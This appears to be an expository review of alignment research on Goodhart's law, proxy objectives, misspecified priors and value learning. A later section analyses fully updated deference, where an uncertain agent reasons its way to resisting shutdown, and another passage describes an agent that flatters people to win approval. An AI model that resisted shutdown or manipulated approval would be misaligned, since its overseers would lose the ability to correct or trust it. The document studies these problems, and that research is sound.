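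The designers can also get e from the probabilities alone if every objective runs from 0 to 1. The total-variation distance between two beliefs is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If that distance is δ, each action's expected value differs by at most δ between the two beliefs, so the agent loses at most 2δ, no matter how many actions it can choose from. In the table of three actions, suppose the encoded weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the ideal weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The distance is 0.1, so the loss can't exceed 0.2. The agent picks B, which is worth 0.5 under the ideal belief, while A is worth 0.55, so it loses 0.05.

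Steep losses weaken this bound, because the same error in a probability can have a much larger effect. Suppose B scores −100 on U, and the ideal belief gives U a weight of 0.1 and each wrong objective 0.45. An agent that gives U no weight picks B and loses about 9.5, though the distance between the beliefs is only 0.1. Fragility therefore protects U when the agent gives it weight, but increases the loss when the agent leaves it out.

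Mistakes can also accumulate when an agent makes many decisions and learns from the results. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Lykouris, Dudík and colleagues (2021) studied Thompson sampling, a method that repeatedly draws a hypothesis from the agent's belief and acts as if it were true. They proved that a wrong prior changes the total expected reward by at most about H²ε, where H is the number of decisions and ε is the total-variation distance between the wrong prior and the correct one. In the worst case, no better bound of this form is possible. If each decision earns between 0 and 1, a hundred decisions earn at most 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

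### Closeness where it has been checked

The 2e bound requires f and g to be close for every action the agent could take. Designers can check their error model only against actions whose results people have seen, and closeness on those actions alone doesn't bound the loss. Suppose the two estimates agree within 0.01 on a thousand familiar actions, all worth between 0 and 1, but on one strange action g is 10 and f is −100. The agent picks the strange action because its g is highest, and does at least 100 worse than it would have with any familiar action.

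A small average gap doesn't help either. An average of 0.01 over a million actions can come from a gap of 10,000 on a single action, and if g is the higher estimate for that action, the agent will probably choose it. The *AISC team report* says the best actions usually lie away from where designers have a lot of data, so the agent always relies heavily on its prior. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* likewise describes optimising against a learned reward as a distributional shift, meaning the system ends up in situations unlike those it learned from.

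The relocation objection is strongest here, but it is a claim about the size of the gap on unfamiliar actions, which can vary. In some cases the problem moves but is otherwise unchanged. This happens in the three-policy example if the two high-scoring policies have the same error. An agent that maximises V picks the best-V policy and ends up 6 below the default. An agent does slightly worse if its designers correctly tell it that the default is better, but it wrongly believes the errors are independent. It picks the near-best policy and ends up 7 below the default.

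In other cases, encoding the belief moves the problem but also makes it smaller. If the ideal probability that beauty matters is 1/2, an agent that maximises happiness alone loses 0.86 in expected value, while one that encodes 4/10 loses about 0.01, a loss that stays the same as the budget grows. Similarly, Armstrong expects wrong numbers to do little harm in the three categories of variable he describes in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. The camp's team also hoped that Bayesian reasoning would leave a smaller gap to bridge, though it had no estimate of how much smaller.

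A reader of the *AISC team report* thought designers should look for priors conservative enough that they could prove a limit on the damage under realistic conditions. Such a proof would have to cover every action open to the agent, and a more powerful agent has more of them. Demski suspects that any belief short of perfect accuracy justifies only a limited amount of optimisation, which is one reason he is interested in rules that choose partly at random. With doubling costs, the even-odds agent is a counterexample, because its loss stays at 0.17 at every budget. With constant costs he is right, so designers would have to know which kind of world the agent was in before they let it optimise without limit.

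## Missing variables and a true objective outside the model

The bounds on how much loss a wrong belief can cause compare two beliefs about the same features of the world. They don't help if people care about a feature that isn't on the agent's list. Armstrong concedes this in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values.

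### What happens to an omitted feature

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of Russell's observation. They make four assumptions.

- People care about L features, each with a lower bound. U is continuous and rises with every feature.
- The agent can reach a state only if its cost stays within a limit. The cost is also continuous and rises with every feature.
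- V depends on fewer than L of the features, and is continuous and rising in those.
- The agent optimises completely, so V eventually approaches its highest feasible value.

Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every feature that V omits is at its lower bound in that state.

1. Suppose an omitted feature is above its lower bound in the final state.
2. Lowering it slightly frees some resources and leaves V unchanged.
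3. The agent can spend those resources on a feature that V includes, which raises V.
4. So V was not at its maximum, and the state was not final.

Neth points out that the proof never uses the assumption about U, so it also covers a proxy that people chose only because it was correlated with what they want. If they care about x and the agent maximises y, x falls to its lower bound, no matter how closely x and y were correlated before.

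An error model doesn't prevent this if all its candidates omit the same feature. The agent's expected utility is a weighted average of functions of the listed features, so it is also a function of those features and the theorem applies to it. Suppose people care about happiness x, beauty y and a third feature z, with U = x + y + z and the constraint 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 20.

| What the agent maximises | x | y | z | U |
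|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness alone | 4.17 | 0 | 0 | 4.17 |
| Happiness, with even odds that beauty matters | 3.66 | 2.66 | 0 | 6.33 |
| Happiness and beauty, with certainty | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0 | 6.50 |
| All three | 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 8.21 |

If the world starts with each feature at 2.5, U starts at 7.5 and the first three agents all lower it. Finding out whether beauty matters would gain people 0.17, while adding z to the list would gain them another 1.71. Neth calls the gap between the best feasible U and the U that a proxy maximiser achieves the "ideal proxy loss". Finding and maximising U is worthwhile whenever this loss exceeds the value of the resources needed to do it. In the example, discovering z is worth ten times as much to designers as finding out whether beauty matters.

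### When the loss is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call their result unsurprising and note that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". People may care so little about the omitted features that the best state has them at their lower bounds anyway. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for a condition that guarantees a loss.

Neth calls their condition Compactness. It requires that, for any level of U, the set of states that the available resources allow and that have at least that much U is closed and bounded, ignoring the lower bounds on features. Moving far enough in any direction therefore either exceeds the available resources or takes U below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds exactly when maximising every proxy that omits a feature pushes U below any given level, provided the lower bound on an omitted feature is low enough. In the two-feature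 example, maximising happiness leaves U at 4.25 when beauty can't fall below 0, at 3.29 when it can't fall below −1, and at about −95.7 when it can't fall below −100.

The paper's example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two into the proxy. Users' attention is finite, which is represented by a cap of 100 on the sum of the four features' squares. If the system starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), true utility U can rise from 16 to about 19.5 until the unused attention runs out, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero. The loss is limited here because pushing a feature below zero increases the sum of squares, which breaks the assumption that lowering a feature always saves resources.

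According to one published NeurIPS review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), the theorem roughly means that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad. This is a fair summary of the size of the loss, but the theorem also shows that the agent will move into that region, whichever features the designers leave out.

One of Neth's two objections to Compactness is that it shows only that a proxy maximiser would make things worse if the lower bounds were low enough. In the two-feature example, people who start at (2, 2) end up slightly better off, because the lower bound on beauty limits how much of it they can lose.

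Neth's other objection is that Compactness excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If U can never fall below some level, the states that are feasible and have at least that much U are simply all the feasible states, and that set has no lower limit. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + exp(−(x + y))), which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks states in the same order. Compactness then fails, but the agent makes the same mistake.

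Neth proposes two conditions in its place. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound in every feasible state where U is highest. Together with the theorem about lower bounds, it implies that maximising V never gives the best feasible outcome. Neth defends it by imagining the features as parties bargaining over fixed resources, with no one representing the omitted features. A good settlement would hardly leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing.

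Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It holds if some omitted feature starts above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. It implies that maximising V eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. For example, a university department that rewards only the number of papers may gain from slightly less significant papers. But if no quantity of insignificant papers would be as good as what it publishes now, Actual Balance holds and the policy will eventually do harm. In the two-feature example, Minimal Balance always holds, while Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2). Both conditions describe the long run, not how soon the harm begins.

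Actual Balance also gives a reason to believe that the default is better than the V-maximising policy, the fact that Armstrong supplies in *All I know is Goodhart*. But an agent whose list omits z can't use that fact. In the three-feature example, someone might tell the agent that the start, with x and y at 2.5, is better than its target state, with both at 3.25. Every candidate that rises with x and y contradicts this, so the agent would have to reject them all. Bayes's rule gives no answer when every hypothesis has been ruled out, though a sensible designer would take this as a sign that the list is incomplete.

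### Wrong counts and wrong classes

Once the agent has a complete list, it can get some things wrong at little cost. Armstrong's three categories of variable, which are ordinary goods, necessities and things that become disastrous when they go negative, help to show which ones. The first class has N₁ candidates, of which n₁ really belong there, and similarly for the other two. Each way of choosing the real ones gives a possible utility function:

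(sum of the chosen v₁) × (product of H(v₂) over the chosen v₂) − (sum of exp(−v₃) over the chosen v₃)

H(v) is a step function, equal to 1 if v is above zero and 0 otherwise, so a single failed necessity cancels all the ordinary goods. The last term grows exponentially as a variable in the third class falls below zero.

The agent averages over all the possible choices, which has a simple effect on each class.

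- An ordinary good appears in a fraction n₁/N₁ of the choices, so it counts with that weight.
- If one candidate necessity fails, the ordinary goods drop to zero in a fraction n₂/N₂ of the choices. Their expected value falls by that fraction.
- A potentially disastrous variable contributes −exp(−v) with weight n₃/N₃.

A wrong count changes only these factors, so Armstrong expects it to do little harm. A variable that is missing from its class has no protection.

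In a simple example, an ordinary good g and a potentially disastrous variable v satisfy g + v = 10, with v no lower than −10. The true objective is g − exp(−v), but the agent weights the penalty exp(−v) by k, which is 1 if the designers have the count right. The agent then chooses v = ln k.

| Weight k on the penalty | v | g | True U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 7.70 | 7.60 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 9.31 | 8.81 |
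| 1 (correct) | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | 10.69 | 8.69 |
| 1/10 | −2.30 | 12.30 | 2.30 |
| 1/100 | −4.61 | 14.61 | −85.4 |
| 0 (v omitted) | −10 | 20 | −22,006 |

Getting the weight wrong by a factor of two hardly matters in either direction. Overestimating it tenfold leads to a loss of 1.4, and underestimating it tenfold to a loss of 6.7. Leaving v out is much worse, and putting it in the wrong class is no better. An agent that treats v as an ordinary good with a weight of 1/2 also pushes it to −10, because it gains a unit of g for each unit of v it gives up.

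Wrong counts can do more harm among the necessities, because the agent then faces an all-or-nothing decision about each one. Suppose the designers have the right list of 100 candidates and the right class, but think 10 are necessary when 20 are. Each candidate the agent lets fail allows it to raise the ordinary goods by 15 per cent. If the agent knew the true count, it would do best to protect all 100. If it believes the designers' count, it lets 24 fail. It then estimates a 94 per cent chance of losing everything, but the remaining cases are good enough to raise its estimate of the expected value by 58 per cent. With 20 true necessities, the expected value falls to about 6 per cent of what it would be if the agent protected all 100.

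A small error in a reward can also cause complete failure if the agent can collect that reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward, M, for reaching its final goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy also gives a small reward for an intermediate goal that is only a means to the final one. The agent can average M/20 a step by staying at the intermediate goal. If it could reach the final goal only once every hundred steps, for example, pursuing that goal would average about M/100 a step. The agent would therefore stay at the intermediate goal forever, and people would get nothing they want.

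Armstrong's classes let designers protect a variable without knowing which direction people prefer. To keep v between a and b, they can put both v − a and b − v in the third class. If very low happiness is a disaster but happiness is otherwise an ordinary good, they can list happiness in the first class and its distance above the danger point in the third. More generally, they can replace the counts with a probability for each possible set of important variables. Armstrong thinks they can be "a bit sloppy" with these probabilities, as long as they include everything they should.

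### The form of the error and the point to stop

Even with a complete list of variables and the right form of objective, the agent may lack the information it most needs, such as when to stop. The reader's example under *All I know is Goodhart* shows this with U = x + 2y and V = x. The table varies the weight of y and the limit on x + y, starting each time from x = 2 and y = 10.

| Weight of y | Limit on x + y | U at the start | U just before y falls | U once y reaches 0 | Where to stop raising x |
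|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 22 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 22 | 22 | 12 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 20 | 7 | 15 | 20 | 20 |

In every row, the error is an unknown weight times y and the limit is linear, but the right place to stop ranges from the starting point to the end. To find it, the agent needs to know where the limit lies and whether a unit of y is worth more than a unit of x.

Compactness fails in all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. With constant costs, one can keep giving up the less valuable feature for more of the other without U ever falling. Neth's conditions separate the third case from the first two, since the first two rows satisfy Actual Balance and the third satisfies neither condition. But they only identify the cases where the agent must stop, not the point at which it must do so.

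An agent would not need the weight if it kept y at 10. It would stop at x = 10, 2 and 10 in the three rows, which is right in the first two and gives up 5 in the third. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. If the omitted features stay fixed, and V ranks the listed ones as U would with the omitted ones at their current values, then every gain in V is an equal gain in U. This is difficult because the agent must hold constant what they call "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

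People could also stop the agent if they see signs that things are getting worse. The reader replied that noticing this requires access to U, or at least to a better proxy than V. Neth thinks people may sometimes know whether U is rising or falling even when they can't measure it. But he adds that the effects may be delayed, and that U may be falling for reasons unrelated to the agent.

### A hypothesis space that misses nothing

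If an error model fails because it omits variables, the obvious response is to include them all. In a comment on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Armstrong agreed that his approach needs realizability and said the set of possible utility functions must be "massive enough that we're confident we didn't miss anything".

But a longer list gives each candidate less weight. In Armstrong's world of 1,005 variables, the agent that maximises the expected average achieves 1.17. Suppose the designers give it 100,000 uncertain candidates instead of 1,000, and 100 of them still matter. Each candidate then has a one in a thousand chance of mattering, so the agent raises it to only 0.014, and the average falls to 0.68. An agent that ignored the uncertain candidates would achieve 0.67. The longer list satisfies realizability but protects almost nothing, unless the designers also know something about which candidates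 are likely to matter.

Adding a hypothesis that "something else matters too" doesn't help, because the agent would also need to know how its actions affect that something. Using many separate models has a similar weakness, since they can all leave out the same thing.

In the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski said that a rich enough set of hypotheses will probably contain some that behave like agents with their own goals, and that designers may have to treat these as adversaries even if nobody added them deliberately. He also thought that designers might have to do without such a large set in practice.

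### An objective defined by a procedure

Armstrong defends realizability mainly by defining U as the output of a procedure. The procedure takes observations of people and applies what he calls "normative assumptions", rules for how each observation should change the agent's estimate of those people's values. This output is the true objective by definition, so it can't lie outside the hypotheses the procedure can produce.

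This guarantees realizability, but it doesn't guarantee that people would be content with the result. In the reader's example, people have only lived with y = 10. A procedure based only on their choices among situations they have experienced could return V = x. The agent would then have no error by the new definition, but people would still lose y. Instead of asking whether U is on the list, the designers now have to ask whether the normative assumptions are right, and getting them wrong has the same effect as omitting a variable.

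That may still be an easier task. Someone who doesn't know what people value might know that people's choices in an emergency reveal less about their values than their considered judgements do. Unlike a list, a rule like that could apply to variables nobody has thought of yet. Demski leaned towards methods that don't assume realizability, partly because "humans don't really have a utility function, not exactly", but he said he might change his mind after thinking more about Armstrong's idea of a procedure.

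Armstrong doesn't claim that a procedure can capture everything. He has argued that there can't be a terrible world whose badness nobody could ever describe. But he thinks people are much more likely to have some uncertainty about their values that no agent's model can include, since by definition nobody can imagine it now.

### Adding variables as concepts change

Armstrong proposes letting the agent add missing variables as its power and knowledge grow. He studies this as "model splintering", in which a single concept in a rough model breaks into several in a finer one. One of his examples is "honour", which once combined integrity, reputation, rank and chastity. People could treat it as one thing while these went together. *Technical model refinement formalism* aims to describe how an agent moves from one imperfect model to another, and represents a model as a set of features, a set of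 possible environments and a probability distribution.

Finding the finer features partly requires learning about the world, which a capable agent may do well. Deciding how much to value them is harder. Suppose happiness (x) and beauty (y) had always been equal, so people had one word for both and valued a state at twice their common level. Once the two can vary separately, x + y, 2x, 2y and twice the smaller of the two all fit every past judgement. An agent that settles on 2x will drive beauty to zero. An agent that gives weight to all four again has an ordinary error model, which now includes the missing variable. So splintering can restore realizability, but only if the agent notices the split before it acts on the old concept and has some way to judge which extensions of people's values are plausible.

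Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a process in which people give the agent a new proxy at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, the safest strategy is to switch the agent off immediately, because it might destroy much of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy utility V. If the agent never wastes resources, people can do better. They work out each feature's sensitivity, which is the extra true utility U from spending slightly more resources on it, and put the most sensitive features into the proxy. V and U then rise together until the world has changed so much that people need to choose a new proxy. If the agent can also keep all other features fixed, repeatedly giving it a proxy made of the most and least sensitive features eventually leads to the best feasible state.

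This requires an agent that changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere when they do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works that would reduce the risk by limiting optimisation power. Neth's main objection is that sensitivities are facts about U. People who could measure every feature and its sensitivity in each state would hardly need a proxy. They would need to know somewhat less than all of U, since only the features at the two extremes matter at any moment, but they would have to know which features those are.

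### Whether there is a true utility function

All three defences assume that a true objective exists for the hypotheses to include. Demski calls this assumption "suspect". He writes that if people's preferences don't amount to a utility function, it isn't clear how to even ask how well the agent has done.

Two of Neth's conditions let us ask part of the question without a numerical utility function. Compactness needs one that is fixed except for its zero point and unit, as temperature is. But Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states, which may leave some pairs unranked, and Minimal Balance needs only a set of best states. So people who can't put a number on beauty can still judge that the agent has made the world worse than it was.

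An error model needs U and V to have numerical values on a common scale, because W is U minus V. If people have only a ranking, they can recognise a Goodhart failure, but no single W describes it. The designers would first have to choose numbers that fit the ranking, and different choices can lead the agent to different actions when it averages over its uncertainty.

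## Learning the error model from people

An agent might learn where its proxy goes wrong by watching what people do and hearing what they object to, so designers may not have to write the error model themselves. If this works, it answers the relocation objection, because designers need only give the agent a way to learn about the error.

### A robot that corrects for overconfidence

Armstrong's robot in the grid of unknown objects relies on its designers' estimate that people care about one object in six. People tend to be overconfident about such estimates. They are much better at telling the robot afterwards that it shouldn't have crushed the vase than at listing in advance everything it shouldn't crush. Armstrong compares this to the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long a project will take even when they try to allow for the habit. One cure is to ignore the project's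 details and look at how long similar projects took.

The robot can treat its designers' estimates the same way. Suppose that people, looking back, care about one object in three. They first tell the robot that the figure is one in twelve. After it crushes too many things they valued, they raise the figure to one in nine. When they hear that they keep underestimating, they raise it to one in six and stop. The robot can see that each correction has fallen short, so it raises its own estimate directly to one in three, and on the next grid it takes a route that risks only one object.

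The robot has to learn from people's complaints what share of objects they value, because it can't work this out from the three estimates. Their denominators fall by three each time, so continuing the pattern would give one in three and then one in zero, which is impossible. Suppose the robot treats the designers' estimate of one in six as equivalent to having seen 12 objects, 2 of them valued. If people then complain about 10 of the next 30 objects it crushes, its estimate rises to 12/42, or 29 per cent. After another 300 objects and 100 complaints, it reaches 33 per cent.

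By then the robot has crushed 110 things that people cared about. That may be tolerable when the things are vases, but this kind of learning, like Demski's calibrated learning, needs a record of mistakes that people survived and noticed.

The robot also has only one number to learn. Armstrong points out that people may value some objects more than others, be content as long as one object of each type survives, or value some objects only in pairs. The agent needs a model rich enough to include preferences that nobody has put into words. For example, people can now give the agent a rough estimate of how fragile their values are, but for most of history nobody had thought of the fragility of value, so an agent would have had no estimate to correct.

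### Errors with zero probability

Armstrong generalised the example into a procedure. The designers give the agent V and their known doubts about it. The agent deduces from people's later behaviour how well the designers encoded those doubts, and the process repeats for other kinds of doubt. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI and philosophy, asked what exactly the designers would encode, and how the agent would find an error that they had ruled out. In his example, some kind of computation is extremely bad, but V assigns it a value of zero and the designers forget to encode any doubt about this, so the agent is certain that the computation is harmless.

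Realizability fails here because the agent gives zero probability to the computation being bad, and no number of complaints can raise it. Even a tiny probability would have been enough. Suppose the agent started with a one in a million probability that the computation is bad, and each complaint is 100 times as likely if it is. Three complaints would bring the odds to about even, and a fourth would bring them to about 100 to 1. The grid robot could correct its designers only because one in three was among the values it considered possible.

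Armstrong replied that this part of his proposal was more an aspiration than a method. His main point, he said, was that Goodhart failures can be defeated in certain circumstances. The agent could also have a belief about how its designers' encoding might be wrong, but that belief would have to cover this kind of mistake, which brings back the regress of beliefs about beliefs.

### Doubt that evidence can't settle

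Dai also worried that the agent's doubt would stop protecting people once the agent resolved it. In *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*, Armstrong answers that some of the doubt he has in mind never resolves. He reserves "uncertainty" for ignorance about the world, which more knowledge can remove, and uses "fuzziness" for how the agent handles an ambiguity that remains even when it knows everything.

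His example is a person who has never thought about population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. In a hundred reasonable simulations, we introduce the person to the subject in slightly different ways and ask for an opinion. The person ends up wanting to maximise total welfare in 45 runs, average welfare in 15, and some compromise between them in 40. We then know everything about this person's potential opinions, but we still have to decide what to count as their actual opinion. We could round the result to total welfare, or normalise the three utility functions and either weight them 45, 15 and 40, weight them equally, or use a softened minimum in case values are fragile.

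An agent with one of these mixtures behaves much like an uncertain agent, except that it never stops hedging. Dai objected that the losses could be astronomical, because the agent would forever devote resources to values that people might have had but don't. He added that the agent would have a reason to obstruct people trying to work out their own values, since they might end up disagreeing with its mixture. People's safety would then depend mostly on having a reliable way to shut it down.

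Armstrong accepts a known loss to avoid a likely disaster, especially because he thinks human values have diminishing returns. The size of the loss depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose an agent splits a budget of one million evenly between ten goods, and people care about only one of them.

| How value grows with resources | Everything spent on the right good | Even split | Share of value kept |
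|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| As the square root | 1,000 | 316 | 32% |
| As the logarithm (base 10) | 6 | 5 | 83% |

With a budget of 10^20, the last share rises to 95 per cent and the other two stay the same. A powerful agent therefore loses little from permanent fuzziness if returns diminish fast enough, but the designers would have to know that this is true of U.

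They would also have to decide how the agent should generalise from examples. Armstrong compares this to training a neural network to recognise dogs from photographs that people have labelled. A good network must sometimes disagree with the labels. People may mistake an oddly posed cat for a dog, or label a picture of a friend as "dog" because the friend is holding up a sign to beg for that label. Programmers make many choices that affect what the network counts as a dog. "Extrapolation desiderata" are the properties we want such choices to have, and Armstrong now thinks the important thing is to model these and the fuzziness correctly.

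Armstrong concedes a good deal to the relocation objection. He says that extrapolating from examples of good behaviour to a set of values is "entirely under human control", so the agent can't discover the right way to do it just by observing more. He also admits that the task is demanding, since an agent that met this standard would have recognised adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a network) as a problem before anyone had conceived of them.

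### When the agent has learned all it can

Ordinary uncertainty makes an agent cautious only while it expects to learn. After that, it maximises the average of its remaining candidates for U, as Demski noted. *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (michaelcohen, 2023) therefore suggests measuring the agent's expected information gain instead of its uncertainty. This gain is the average KL divergence between the agent's present beliefs and its beliefs some number of steps later. It goes to zero in the long run, so the agent needs a good grasp of U before then.

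Some researchers hoped that uncertainty would at least make an agent corrigible, meaning it would let people correct it or switch it off. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley studies "assistance games", in which an agent tries to maximise people's utility function but has to infer it from what they do. If they reach for the off switch, the agent learns that it was probably doing something wrong.

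The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, calls its objection the problem of fully updated deference. In its example, an agent has three candidate utility functions, and for each one it can reach an outcome worth 1 under that function and 0 under the other two. The agent starts maximising the first function, and people move to switch it off. It concludes that the first function is wrong and considers the second and third equally likely. People know which one is right, and without the agent they would achieve an outcome worth 0.7 under it.

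| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Carries on with the first function | 0 |
| Switches to the second function, or to the third | 0.5 |
| Maximises the average of the second and third | 0.5 |
| Lets people switch it off | 0.7 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns which function is right at a cost of 0.05, then maximises it | 0.95 |

Without the last row, the agent would let people switch it off. More uncertainty would strengthen this preference, because a guess among n equally probable functions of this kind is worth only 1/n. But learning is worth 0.95 for any number of functions, as long as finding the right one always reduces the value by the same amount. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, even while it is still uncertain.

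Letting people take over is worth 0.7 only because they act differently depending on which utility function is right. An agent that believes this can learn the function by watching them, so designers would struggle to make it believe that it can't learn from people. If people would act the same way in every case, the agent can probably find a policy that does better than theirs according to every remaining candidate function. If no observation could ever show which function is right, the agent treats its average over the candidates as a fixed utility function.

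One reader thought the example undervalued shutdown, since people would probably build an improved version of the agent after shutting it down. If they could achieve 0.97 with the new version's help, the agent would prefer to be switched off. Its deference would then depend on its estimate of its successor, which may also be wrong.

### Whether refusing would be a mistake

Ivan Vendrov replied that resisting shutdown isn't necessarily bad for people. If the true objective is one of the three candidates and the agent's other beliefs are accurate, people get 0.95 instead of 0.7. In the original argument, however, the agent gives the true objective no probability. If the true objective is a fourth function, and the agent's final outcome is worth 0 by that function, people get 0 instead of 0.7. Vendrov concludes that the underlying problem is a misspecified prior.

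An agent can also be highly capable and still have false beliefs. Vendrov thinks developers may favour systems that take effective actions over systems that keep their beliefs accurate, because accuracy takes resources that competitors may not devote to it. He counts this as the second part of the problem, and it affects many other approaches to alignment.

His reply separates the claim that an agent will resist shutdown, which the table supports, from the claim that this will hurt people, which requires a further mistake in the agent's beliefs. But corrigibility was supposed to protect people when the designers had made such a mistake, so an example without the mistake also lacks the main reason for wanting an off switch.

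Vendrov doesn't claim to have shown that uncertainty is a promising approach. He largely agrees with Rohin Shah, and writes that the approach "smuggles all the complexity of alignment" into other parts of the problem. He isn't sure whether this is progress or a wrong-way reduction, the former GiveWell analyst's term for priors that nobody has. Shah identified two of those parts in his comments on michaelcohen's post. It is hard to create a prior that is sure to include the truth with a non-trivial probability, and hard to interpret observations correctly as evidence about utility functions. If both problems disappeared, Shah would be content with an agent that maximised expected utility and refused to be shut down, which he describes as aligned but not corrigible.

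To interpret people's actions, the agent needs to know how likely each action is under each candidate. Shah says this likelihood is "arbitrary and not a fact about the world". *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* uses the example of someone who orders Sichuan hot pot in a restaurant. Suppose the agent starts with even odds that the diner likes it. If it assumes that people order it 80 per cent of the time when they like it and 20 per cent when they don't, seeing the order raises its probability that the diner likes it to 80 per cent. The same order leaves that probability at 50 per cent if the agent assumes that the diner is trying to impress a companion and would order it either way.

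The agent may also be able to influence this evidence. Suppose it assumes that people approve of a plan 80 per cent of the time if the plan is good and 20 per cent if it is bad. It also knows that flattering them would get their approval every time. If it starts from even odds, it can predict that flattery would raise its probability that the plan is good to 80 per cent. A consistent Bayesian can't expect its beliefs to move in a known direction, so the agent's assumption about approval must account for how it got that approval.

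Russell defends writing a rule for learning values instead of writing down the values themselves. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, printed in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), he compares this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. He argues that writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the answer, even though one could describe it as just moving the problem up a level. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning people's values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But he thinks an agent that followed any rule anyone can currently state, until more evidence wasn't worth collecting, would still end up with an average far from what people want. The analogy is weakest on the proof, because mathematicians can define a square root exactly and check an answer by squaring it.

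Russell also thinks a slightly wrong prior would do little harm. If the prior omits the true objective but includes one that is 0.1 per cent different, people would get at least 99.9 per cent of the utility they could have had. This holds by definition, because he measures the difference by what people lose when the agent maximises the substitute. Whether a learning rule would find such a substitute remains open. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two men disagree mainly about whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of people's utility that people can't correct.

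Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, takes the argument about deference to show that uncertainty doesn't remove the need for a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of infinite data. Many researchers turned to corrigibility because they find that procedure so hard to write. Christiano thinks one could still be optimistic if the limit is far away. As he understands Russell's view, cognitive science might keep up with AI, so that people always have a model of themselves good enough for the systems they are using.

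Another commenter asked why anyone would put the prior into a superintelligent agent before it had learned anything. Designers could train it on people first and inspect the preferences it had learned. This would avoid the mistakes an agent makes early in learning, but designers would still need the right prior and a way to recognise a good result.

### Separating what people want from their mistakes

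In the limit that Christiano describes, an agent could predict everything people do and still not know what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. They call the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all of the person's biases and errors, a planner. An explanation of behaviour therefore pairs a planner with a reward function. An agent that knows the behaviour perfectly can rule out a pair only if the pair predicts different behaviour.

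Any reward function fits a person's observed behaviour, because the agent can pair it with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. The table lists five ways to explain why someone buys cake every day.

| Assumed planner | Assumed reward |
|---|---|
| Fairly rational, but weak-willed | Likes cake, but likes good health more |
| Does the same thing whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
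| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| The first planner, reversed | The first reward, reversed |

All five make identical predictions, but an agent would act very differently depending on which one it believed. Under the third, the person's life is already perfect, so the agent should preserve everything in it, including the mistakes. Under the fourth, the person always makes the worst available choice. An agent that gave even odds to a reward function and its negative would calculate an average reward of zero for every policy, so it would have no reason to choose one over another.

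The agent also can't guarantee low regret by hedging across the possible reward functions. Regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward a policy achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem showing that, for any policy the agent follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst regret possible under any policy and any reward function, and human behaviour can't rule that function out.

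When several explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that in any reasonable programming language, the second, third and fourth explanations are close to the simplest possible, since each needs little more than a record of the behaviour. The fifth is about as complex as the first, because reversing both parts takes only a short instruction.

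They argue that an explanation people would accept is much longer, because it has to specify details such as how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what someone will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If these details add 100 bits and each bit halves the probability, the odds against the acceptable explanation are about 10^30 to 1. This part of their argument is a conjecture, since nobody has precisely defined an acceptable explanation. The reversed explanation may be less of a threat than it looks, because even ten extra bits would make it about 1,000 times less probable than the original. But that doesn't help against the three explanations that are shorter than the original.

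Broadening the range of explanations has a similar problem. A commenter on Armstrong's proposal noted that the best predictor of a person may be something like a microscopic physical model, which has no term for what the person wants. The agent would have to judge models by more than their predictive accuracy.

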